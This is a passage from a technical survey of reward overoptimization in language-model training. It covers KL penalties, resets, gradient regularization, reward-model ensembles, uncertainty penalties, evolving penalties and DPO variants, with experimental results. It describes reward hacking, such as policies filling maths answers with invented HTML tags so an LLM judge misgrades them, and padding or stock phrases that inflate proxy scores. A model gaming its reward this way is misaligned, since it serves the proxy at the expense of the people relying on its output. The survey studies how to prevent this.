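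It is hard to say how much of this came from the resets, because the team also changed the data, the reward, the number of answers per problem and the maximum length during training. Some of their validation problems also came from the benchmarks used in the final evaluation. More importantly for preference training, they could see when quality fell because they could check the answers. A developer with only a learned reward would not have known when to reset.

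### Resets in preference training

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie et al., 2023) describes an earlier method that moves the policy back instead of moving the reference forward. The method keeps a running average of the model's weights during training. At regular intervals, it replaces the model with this average and then resets the average to the initial model. Training resumes from a policy that has drifted less, and the policy quickly recovers its reward.

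They first tested it on a task where the damage is easy to measure. One model translated French into English and a second translated the English into German. Training used only French and German texts, so nothing rewarded good English in between. BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, shows what happened:

| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
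| Reinforcement learning alone | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept nearly all of the improvement in German without the loss in English. The KL penalty prevented little of that loss, although the researchers chose its strength after only a small search.

The largest test used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with LoRA, trained to answer technical questions. PPO with a KL penalty reduced the share of programming problems the model solved on its first attempt from 11.0% to 7.8%. Elastic Reset kept the share at 11.0% and raised the proxy reward slightly more. Noukhovitch and colleagues had no gold reward, so they measured the gain with the reward model used in training and two others trained the same way, which probably share its errors. They also chose the time between resets by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting,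 and they say the method is sensitive to that choice.

Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They used it to label pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, then trained proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained four policies with GRPO and a KL penalty, either keeping the original reference policy or replacing it with the current policy at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's summary above the one in the dataset.

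| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Original reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, a weaker penalty should achieve the same result as resets. Each round multiplies the current probabilities by e^(reward/β), so after k completed rounds the resting point is the same as for a single run at β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should lead to the same policy as one long run at β = 0.06. If rewards are normally distributed, five rounds lead to 25 times the divergence of one round. Resets remove the fixed resting point, so the developer again has to decide when to stop.

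Ackermann and colleagues compared two runs of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, one at β = 0.3 with resets and one at β = 0.06 without them. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. No fixed β matched the resets at a given divergence. A decaying penalty, which kept the original reference policy and used β/i in round i, did better than any fixed β but worse than the resets. They attribute this to resets keeping the policy near the good region found in the previous round, which a weaker penalty toward the original reference policy doesn't do.

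These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a KL penalty is only a form of early stopping. The path that training takes can matter as well as how far the policy moves from the initial model, and we can't tell from the proxy reward which path was better.

### Flat and sharp maxima

Ackermann and colleagues found that, in each round, the proxy reward and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient used to update the weights) rose quickly at first. The reward then levelled off, and the gradient norm gradually fell. As it fell, the reward model's ranking of the policy's current answers agreed more closely with the gold model's. Because this improvement came after the proxy reward had stopped rising, longer rounds generally worked better, although rounds of 400 steps took too much compute.

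Their theory links this to the shape of the reward around the policy's answers. Suppose that two nearly identical answers can differ only slightly in true quality. If the proxy gives them very different rewards, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Let D be the largest difference in true quality between two such answers, let K be a larger number, and let P be the probability that two answers from the policy are nearly identical and yet more than K apart in proxy reward. The proxy's Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least:

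2 × (σ(K) − σ(D))² × P

With D = 0.5, K = 2 and P = 30%, the excess is at least 0.04. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy reward produces many such pairs, while at a flat maximum this kind of error is rare because similar answers earn similar rewards. The full proof assumes that answers are points in a continuous space with normally distributed noise. Text does not fit that assumption, so the support for applying the result to language models comes from the experiments.

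If flat maxima are safer, a developer can aim for them directly. *Gradient regularization* adds a penalty on the squared gradient norm. At each step, training computes the gradient g, moves the weights a tiny distance ε along it, and computes a second gradient g′ from the same answers. The model then returns to its original weights and takes a step using:

g + γ × (g′ − g) / ε

The second term reflects how quickly the gradient changes nearby, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method adds little time because generating the answers takes much longer than updating the weights. In one setup, generating a batch took 7.4 seconds, and the method increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

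Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaFarm instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the preference labels and the final verdicts. These are the win rates against the answers in the dataset:

| Restraint | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
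| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

All of these runs used early stopping based on the win rate during training. The table therefore shows how high each method peaked, but not how much quality would have been lost by continuing. Developers who have only the proxy reward can't find the peak this way. The runs without a restraint did badly even with early stopping, so a well-timed stop didn't make the restraint unnecessary.

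The researchers repeated the process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with three different starting policies and reward models. Gradient regularization did clearly better with the two weaker reward models, and resets did better with the strongest, by 42.4% to 40.2%. Runs with a KL penalty stopped after 20 to 41 minutes, and runs with gradient regularization after 8.5 to 22 minutes. Although the model size and task were the same, stopping after a fixed number of steps would have missed the peak by a wide margin in some of these runs.

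### The same problems with a weaker judge

The most striking result comes from GSM8K, a set of maths problems on which Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models with either of two rewards for correctness. One was a program that compared the final answer with the true one. The other was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the problem, the true answer and the policy's reasoning, and produced a score from 1 to 5. Both setups also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives the share of test problems the trained models solved.

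| Restraint | Program, 0.5 billion | Program, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program scoring answers, leaving out the KL penalty did no harm, and the smaller model did better without it. With the judge, the larger model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. When the smaller model was trained without a restraint, the judge's scores climbed steeply while accuracy peaked early and then declined. The answers had filled with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which caused the judge to misgrade them. The gradient norm rose as the reward hacking began, so it might serve as a warning.

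The judge's scores had a fixed maximum, so the heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply to this collapse, and a bounded error was enough to cause it. Both setups used the same problems, and a program could have checked every answer. Whether a developer can safely drop the penalty therefore depends on how the reward is computed, not on whether the task has checkable answers.

The collapse to 1.9% comes from a single run, and only the smaller model has three runs per method. The researchers describe no early stopping in this experiment, so it shows what happens when an unrestrained run goes on too long. The comparison between the two restraints is less certain, because the researchers carried over the strength of each from the earlier experiments without tuning it. They also tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and used the larger, while the KL runs used the smaller. A better-tuned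 KL penalty might narrow the 12-point gap.

Even when the reward comes from an exact check, performance can peak and then fall. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a restraint improved at all difficulty levels for 250 steps. By step 1,000, its accuracy on the hardest group had fallen from 15.2% to 14.3%, while its accuracy on the easiest group had risen from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2% over the same period. Gains on easy problems can keep the average reward rising while the model gets worse at hard ones.

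Gradient regularization has its own setting, γ, that needs tuning. With one run per value on the summarization task, the win rate was 48.7% at γ = 0.0003, 58.4% at 0.001 and 47.6% at 0.01. The researchers also had to tune γ for preference training, just as they had to tune β.

They also warn that a proxy can have maxima that are flat but wrong. Gradient regularization could then push training toward reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They saw no such case in their experiments, but a proxy that consistently gives longer answers higher rewards might produce one. Similar answers would still get similar rewards, so the error could not be detected from the shape of the reward.

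## Reward models that score cautiously

A KL penalty discourages every move away from the reference policy, including moves toward clearly better answers. Developers can instead use a cautious reward, which lowers scores only where they are likely to be wrong, so that the answers responsible for the fall in quality stop scoring well. If this works, quality starts to fall later in training or not at all, and the choice of stopping point matters less.

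### Three reward models and two answers

The most common approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores. Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt:

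| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

A has the higher mean score, and B has the higher minimum. B also scores higher under the variance penalty used here, but A would score higher if λ were below about 0.31. Cautious scoring prevents a mistake if models 1 and 2 have overrated A, but it rejects the better answer if model 3 has underrated A.

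Taking the minimum makes sense only if the models' scores share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry rewards lack. If both of model 3's scores were 5 higher, the minimum would be 2.8 for A and 1.5 for B, so A would win. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero.

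### How well ensembles work

Coste and colleagues reported that cautious ensembles "practically eliminate" overoptimization in best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles help but leave serious errors in place, and they explicitly contrast their results with the earlier ones. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
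| Preference labels | A 7-billion-parameter gold model, with 25% of labels flipped in the noisy version | Human judges, for two of three tasks |
| Ensemble | Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | Five models with different fine-tuning or pretraining seeds |
| Measure of quality | The same gold model | A larger reward model trained on the same data, and a separate language model, PaLM 2 |
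| Largest n in best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 |
| PPO | 3,000 steps in most runs | Roughly to convergence at each KL penalty |

In the synthetic experiment with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold reward of best-of-n over that of the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, while taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not.

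Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious scores reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably. Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble's scores grew about 2.5 times when PPO maximized the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty.

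Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. At a given size, the 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on held-out data. Their scores differed much more on the answers that optimization produced, especially between models from different pretraining runs.

On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the unoptimized policy in 85.3% of comparisons, as scored by a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. Combining the scores by mean, median or a variance-based penalty made little difference, but taking the minimum generally did worse.

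Quality as measured by the larger reward model often fell when PPO trained against a single reward model or a fine-tuning ensemble. It fell with pretraining ensembles only when their members were the smallest models. Evaluations by PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data, showed more decline than those by the larger reward model.

That difference between judges may explain part of the dispute. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both labelled the data and judged the results, so any flaw it rewarded counted as quality. The experiment can therefore show that ensembles resist random errors in training, but it can't reveal flaws the proxies learned from the gold model. The two sets of results also agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both found that ensembles alone did not fully protect PPO.

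### Why the members fail together

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for specific exploits in policies trained with 770-million-parameter reward models. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the assistant data contained lists. After PPO, the share rose to roughly 50% with the pretraining ensemble and with three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid. In each case the ensemble's members all scored the change as an improvement, so combining their scores didn't help.

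Suppose that each model's error on an answer is the sum of a shared part, with variance S, and an independent part, with variance E. The mean of n models then has an error variance of:

S + E/n

If S and E both equal 1, five models reduce the error variance from 2 to 1.2, and adding more can't reduce it below 1. Disagreement between the members measures only E, so a variance penalty can't detect the shared error. If all three models in the earlier example scored a padded answer at 2.5, that answer would beat both A and B under every rule.

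Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, as reward models are added to an ensemble, the true quality of the best KL-penalized policy approaches what it would be if training used the average reward of all the models that the same procedure could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the biased result.

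Models trained on the same pairs learn the same accidental patterns. In the Reddit data, the preferred summaries contained slightly more text copied from the posts, and optimization greatly amplified this difference. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also start with the same internal features, so they tend to extend those patterns to unfamiliar answers in the same way. Models in an ensemble usually score answers near the boundary between good and bad differently, but they can all make the same mistake on answers far from the training data, and optimization moves the policy toward those answers.

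Using evaluators from different model families doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy on grade-school maths problems still peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that the risk from shared errors can be estimated only with information from outside the ensemble.

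### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

Running five large reward models during training takes a lot of memory and compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys alternatives that use less of both. They give one model several output layers, train several LoRA adapters, or average the weights of several reward models into one. In the first two, the scores all depend on the same base model, so they share a source of error.

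Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. Its last layer turns an answer into a list of features, e, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The method estimates the uncertainty of that reward as:

b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

Here b sets the overall size of the uncertainty. The matrix M is the sum of e eᵀ over all answers in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose there are two features, and the data contain 100 answers with only the first and one with only the second. If the multiple is 1, M has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. The uncertainty is then 0.10b for a new answer with only the first feature and 0.71b for one with only the second.

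Zhang and colleagues tested the estimate with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. They measured how closely the uncertainty followed the gap between proxy and gold reward during PPO:

| Source of uncertainty | Correlation on assistant dialogues | Correlation on Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of one 7-billion model | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Three 7-billion models | 0.98 | 0.91 |
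| Three 3-billion models | 0.79 | −0.59 |

The ensemble of smaller models was a poor guide on summaries, and adding two more members didn't fix it. The high correlations may arise partly because both quantities grow during training.

A simple penalty subtracts each answer's uncertainty from its reward. This can be too pessimistic because it assumes the reward model is wrong in the worst possible way for every answer at once. AdvPO instead searches for one plausible set of last-layer weights for the reward model that gives the policy's answers the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference answers. Training then improves the policy against those weights.

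With reward models trained on human preferences, AdvPO's summaries won 75% of comparisons with ordinary PPO's and lost 18%. GPT-4 judged the 100 pairs, and human annotators settled the cases where its verdict was a tie or depended on the order of the answers. Some of this advantage came from AdvPO's use of good reference summaries. When PPO used them too, AdvPO won 55% of comparisons and lost 39%. On assistant dialogues, where the reference answers were less consistent, AdvPO won 31% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 20%, with the rest tied.

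The matrix M contains the features of the training answers but not their labels. An answer that resembles the training answers can therefore get a low uncertainty even if the judges consistently misjudged answers like it.

### Adding penalties as exploits appear

Another option is to watch for exploits during the run and penalize each one as it appears. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, call their version Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores and looks for undesirable habits in the answers that training is reinforcing. It can add one written penalty at a time, and only if the habit appears for at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the current list. The training reward is:

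reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

The list drops a penalty when no sampled answer triggers it any longer.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on counseling replies and, separately, on short stories. They used benchmark scores to estimate true quality:

| Reward | Counseling: peak, then step 200 | Stories: peak, then step 200 |
|---|---|---|
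| Reward model alone | 3.69, 3.37 | 58.9, 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92, 3.80 | 62.1, 60.5 |

Quality still fell after the peak, but by less than half as much, and the peak was higher. With the reward model alone, about 60% of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counseling benchmark, which could have favored the method. But the difference at step 200 was slightly larger when a different model, Kimi-K3, did the grading.

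The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 preference pairs from the exploits they had found, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs was almost unchanged, at 78.6% compared with 78.5% before. Training against it produced another peak and decline, mostly with different exploits.

Evolving penalties can correct a habit only after it has appeared in several answers. They also depend on the model that writes them, which may not penalize lists or flattery if it shares the reward model's bias toward them.

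### Caps and the information needed to set them

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) capped each reward at the level where raising it further starts to lower quality. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured word overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality metrics as a proxy for true quality.

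Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while requiring each average reward to meet its threshold. It raises a reward's weight when the reward is below its threshold and lowers the weight when the reward is above, making the weight negative if necessary. It reached higher quality than PPO with fixed weights and remained more stable when training ran three times as long.

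The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality level off at a lower value, and setting them 10% too high let training continue past the useful range. Each reward's threshold also depended on the other reward, because the two were correlated. Moskovitz and colleagues found the thresholds by measuring quality throughout ten training runs. They then tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run of twice the usual length, which worked well but still required repeated quality measurements. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model and again used a gold model to find the threshold.

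A developer with these measurements could simply stop an ordinary run at its peak. Caps are more useful when several rewards stop being informative at different times, because no single stopping point suits them all. The other methods need less information about true quality, though some of the researchers used it anyway:

| Method | Setting | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of an ensemble | Strength of the added KL penalty | Final gold reward |
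| Variance penalty | λ and the KL penalty | Final gold reward, though most reasonable values of λ worked |
| AdvPO | Size of the region of plausible weights | Proxy reward on validation prompts, provided that uncertainty stopped rising |
| Evolving penalties | Weight of each penalty | Fixed at 0.5 |
| Caps | One threshold per reward | Quality measured throughout training |

Developers who can afford some true-quality scores can compare cautious rewards before training. They sample answers from the reference policy, score them with both the proxy and a trusted judge, and calculate:

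average of (true quality × e^(proxy/β)) / average of e^(proxy/β)

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, for a single prompt, this estimates the true quality of the best policy at a given β. The same scored answers can be used to compare the mean, the minimum and several variance penalties. In their tests of such estimates, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, which is affordable with a strong model as the judge but rarely with human judges. At small β, where overoptimization is most likely, the estimate is least reliable because a few high-scoring answers dominate both averages.

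## DPO and its variants: which losses keep pushing and which stop

DPO has no separate reward model, so developers can't make its reward more conservative by combining several models or adding penalties to a score. Any limit on how far training separates the two answers in each pair has to come from the loss function. Some losses fix that distance in advance, but with DPO's own loss it depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the number of steps.

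### A loss with no lowest point

DPO starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π_ref(answer) × e^(reward/β) / Z. Solving it for the reward gives:

reward = β log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + β log Z

Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The difference in reward is then β times the *margin*, which measures how much more the trained model favors the chosen answer than the reference policy does:

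margin = log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to β × margin, or −log σ(β × margin). Its slope with respect to the margin is −β σ(−β × margin). Because σ is always above zero, this slope is always negative, and a wider margin always lowers the loss. The slope shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps separating any pair that the model can tell apart.

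The loss would have a minimum at a finite margin if the data included disagreement between judges about the same pair of answers. If 80% of many judges chose the first answer, the loss would be smallest where β × margin equals log 4, which is a margin of 13.9 at β = 0.1. But preference datasets usually contain one verdict per pair, which has the same effect on the loss as a unanimous vote.

Two well-known alternatives do have an end. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the loss (margin − 1/(2β))², which is smallest at a margin of exactly 1/(2β). SLiC, short for Sequence Likelihood Calibration, uses max(0, 1 − β × margin), which is flat once the margin passes 1/β. These are the slopes at β = 0.1:

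| Margin | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | −0.1 | −10 |
| 5 | −0.038 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.012 | 0 | +30 |
| 50 | −0.0007 | 0 | +90 |

The signs can be compared across columns, but the sizes cannot, because each loss needs its own learning rate. When the margin is 20, DPO training still increases it, SLiC training leaves it unchanged, and IPO training reduces it.

### Where DPO runs come to rest

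In practice a DPO run does slow to a halt, because the slope becomes too small to matter. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, represents this with a tolerance τ, the slope below which further updates make no noticeable difference. The tolerance lumps together the noise in the gradients, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting β σ(−β × margin) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives:

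margin at rest = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

The slope is steepest at the start of training, where the margin is zero and the slope's size is β/2. If β/2 is no larger than τ, the run never gets going, and Kruzhilov calls this range of β the dead zone. With τ = 0.0006, the formula gives:

| β | Size of DPO's slope at the start | DPO's margin at rest | IPO's fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 (dead zone) | 500 |
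| 0.002 | 0.001 | 424 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 275 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 51 | 5 |

Lowering β lets the model move further from the reference policy only up to a point, even though developers commonly treat β as the strength of the pull toward that policy. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the margin about fivefold, but reducing it further to 0.002 increases the margin by only about half. The margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ, here about 0.0028, and below 0.0012 the model does not move from its starting point.

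These values of β are smaller than most developers use, but the pattern appeared in real training. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with LoRA on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, using plain gradient descent. The final KL divergence was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. At the smallest β, it barely changed. The gradients at the first step were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

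The formula fits these runs well, but it could not have predicted them because the value of τ was estimated from the same runs. AdamW, the optimizer most developers use, rescales each update, which hides much of the effect until β is very small.

DPO has no natural stopping point because the tolerance τ depends on the training run, not on the loss. A longer run or a steadier gradient lowers τ, and halving τ raises the resting margin by about 7 at β = 0.1 and about 72 at β = 0.01.

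The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin, so it is also a poor way to compare runs with different β. Kruzhilov trained one model at β = 0.01 and another at β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one had about three times the KL divergence of the other, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points.

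Dividing the loss by β removes the dead zone. The slope becomes −σ(−β × margin), which starts at the same size for every β, so a smaller β always allows a wider margin. The best policy stays the same, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim better results than a well-tuned DPO run. The change makes β easier to interpret, but the new slope never reaches zero either, so developers still have to decide when to stop training.

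### How early quality peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* is the main study of what this does to quality. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They ran DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each, for one epoch (one pass through the data), and also tested checkpoints saved during training. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries of 256 new posts beat those in the dataset.

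With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a small β, which allows more divergence, mostly reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch, after about 23,000 pairs (180 updates). Their win rate then fell while the divergence kept rising. The usual practice of training for at least one full epoch would have taken four times as long as it took to reach the peak. Each run had only a few saved checkpoints, so the real peaks may have come somewhat earlier or later.

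IPO held up better than DPO. It ended at a lower divergence for the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters its win rate showed little or no decline. SLiC did about as badly as DPO even though the slope of its loss also reaches zero, possibly because SLiC, unlike IPO, doesn't pull a margin back once it passes the limit. Training on one pair also changes the margins of similar pairs, so many margins can pass the limit without being pushed directly.

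The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the larger ones at the same β, performed worse and began to decline almost immediately. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, a larger policy peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one. With DPO, though, the model being trained also serves as the reward model, so a smaller model is also a weaker proxy.

For each checkpoint, the researchers sampled answers to new prompts and used linear regression to measure how much of the variation in the model's implicit reward, log(π/π_ref), was explained by answer length. Length explained considerably more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more when a large β kept the KL budget small. The researchers hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected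 answers. In human preference data, that feature is often length.

With a length penalty added to training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate still rose and then fell, possibly more sharply than without the penalty. DPO and SLiC also overoptimized with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness.

These results show less clearly how gradually DPO gets worse when over-trained. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning one. The two formulas give similar curves near the peak but very different ones well beyond it.

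### Where the probability goes

DPO can overoptimize even though it never scores new answers during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* attributes this to a loss that constrains too little. A margin of 10 could mean that the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 5 and the rejected answer's fell by 5, or that they fell by 20 and 30 respectively. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second, nearly all of their probability has moved to answers that nobody compared.

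The simplest case has three possible answers, A, B and C, and two contradictory verdicts, one for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also does so has the lowest possible loss. One such policy splits its answers evenly between A and B, and another almost always gives C, even though the data contain no information about C.

The same drift appeared in a small artificial task, in which a recurrent network learned to choose a path through a tree with three branches at each step. The network then received a single preference between two paths, and training continued. Under all three losses, much of the probability moved to paths outside the data, and repeated DPO runs moved it to different paths.

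In language models the drift shows up as a fall in the probability of the chosen answers, which researchers call likelihood displacement. It sounds like a plain malfunction, since training is supposed to favor those answers. Up to a point, however, it is unavoidable. Before DPO, developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen answers, so those answers resemble its own samples. For samples from the reference policy:

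average of log(π / π_ref) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right-hand side is the negative of the divergence with the two policies swapped, so it is below zero for any model that differs from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two acceptable answers equally often, and training raises the better one to 80%. The average log-ratio over the reference policy's answers is then half of log 1.6 plus half of log 0.4, or −0.22, so their average log-likelihood has fallen even though the model has improved.

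When the researchers plotted win rates against the fall in likelihood of held-out chosen answers, they got the same hump as before. Win rates improved when the fall was modest and declined when it was large. A developer therefore shouldn't stop a run merely because the chosen answers have become less likely.

The fall is harmful when the probability goes to worse answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, constructed an example with four answers, two of them too rare to appear in the data. The model can represent only two reward functions. One gives the first rare answer a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, and the other reverses them. Both fit the data equally well, so training may settle on the wrong one. At β = 0.1, the result is:

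| Answer | Reference policy | True reward | Mistaken reward | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Rare and excellent | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Rare and bad | 5% | 0 | 1 | 94% |
| Common and poor | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The safe answer is the best one in the data, but its probability falls from 50% to 6%, and the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03.

### What the data have to cover

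No method could reliably find the excellent answer in this example, because the data contain no information about it. A good method should still give the safe answer most of the time. Whether it can do so with a reasonable amount of data depends on coverage, the measure C from the analysis of best-of-n. C is 1/0.5 = 2 for a policy that always gives the safe answer and 1/0.05 = 20 for one that always gives the rare bad answer.

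Under a *single-policy* guarantee, the number of comparisons needed to match a target policy depends only on how well the data cover that target, so a developer who wants to do as well as the safe answer needs only enough data about that answer. Under an *all-policy* guarantee, the number depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could learn. The data must then also include enough examples of every bad answer the model might come to prefer, because only comparisons can show that those answers are bad. If the rare answers each had a probability of 0.05%, C would still be 2 for the safe answer, but its worst-case value would be 2,000.

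The known guarantees for DPO are of the all-policy kind, which is the theoretical counterpart of its tendency to overoptimize. Researchers have proposed several repairs, with different kinds of assurance:

| Repair | What it changes | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Added supervised term | Training also imitates known answers | Single-policy guarantee, under a condition that neural networks don't meet |
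| Chi-squared regularization | Large increases in an answer's probability cost much more | Single-policy guarantee, if the reference policy wrote the answers in the pairs |
| PEPO | An ensemble gives only answers that all its members find likely | Single-policy guarantee whoever wrote the answers, but only without generalization between prompts |
| SquaredPO | The pull toward the reference policy strengthens as an answer becomes less likely | It meets a necessary condition for avoiding displacement |
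| Moving reference | The reference policy changes during training | No such guarantee |

### Holding on to known answers

The most direct fix adds to the DPO loss a supervised term that rewards the model for giving high probability to answers from the reference policy or, in practice, to the chosen answers. Moving probability away from those answers increases this term.

The proof that this works assumes convexity, meaning that if a model can represent two policies, it can also represent every mixture of them. Neural networks with a fixed architecture don't have this property. Huang, Zhan and colleagues proved that the guarantee can fail without it, as it does in the four-answer example. Their result concerns the worst case, so the added term may still help on ordinary data.

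Chi-squared preference optimization changes one line of DPO. DPO compares log r for the two answers, where r is the ratio π(answer)/π_ref(answer), and the new method compares r + log r. Raising an answer's probability from its reference value to ten times that value adds 2.3 to DPO's quantity and 11.3 to the new one, so the same estimated reward leads to a much smaller increase in probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, compared with roughly 11 times under the new method's penalty.

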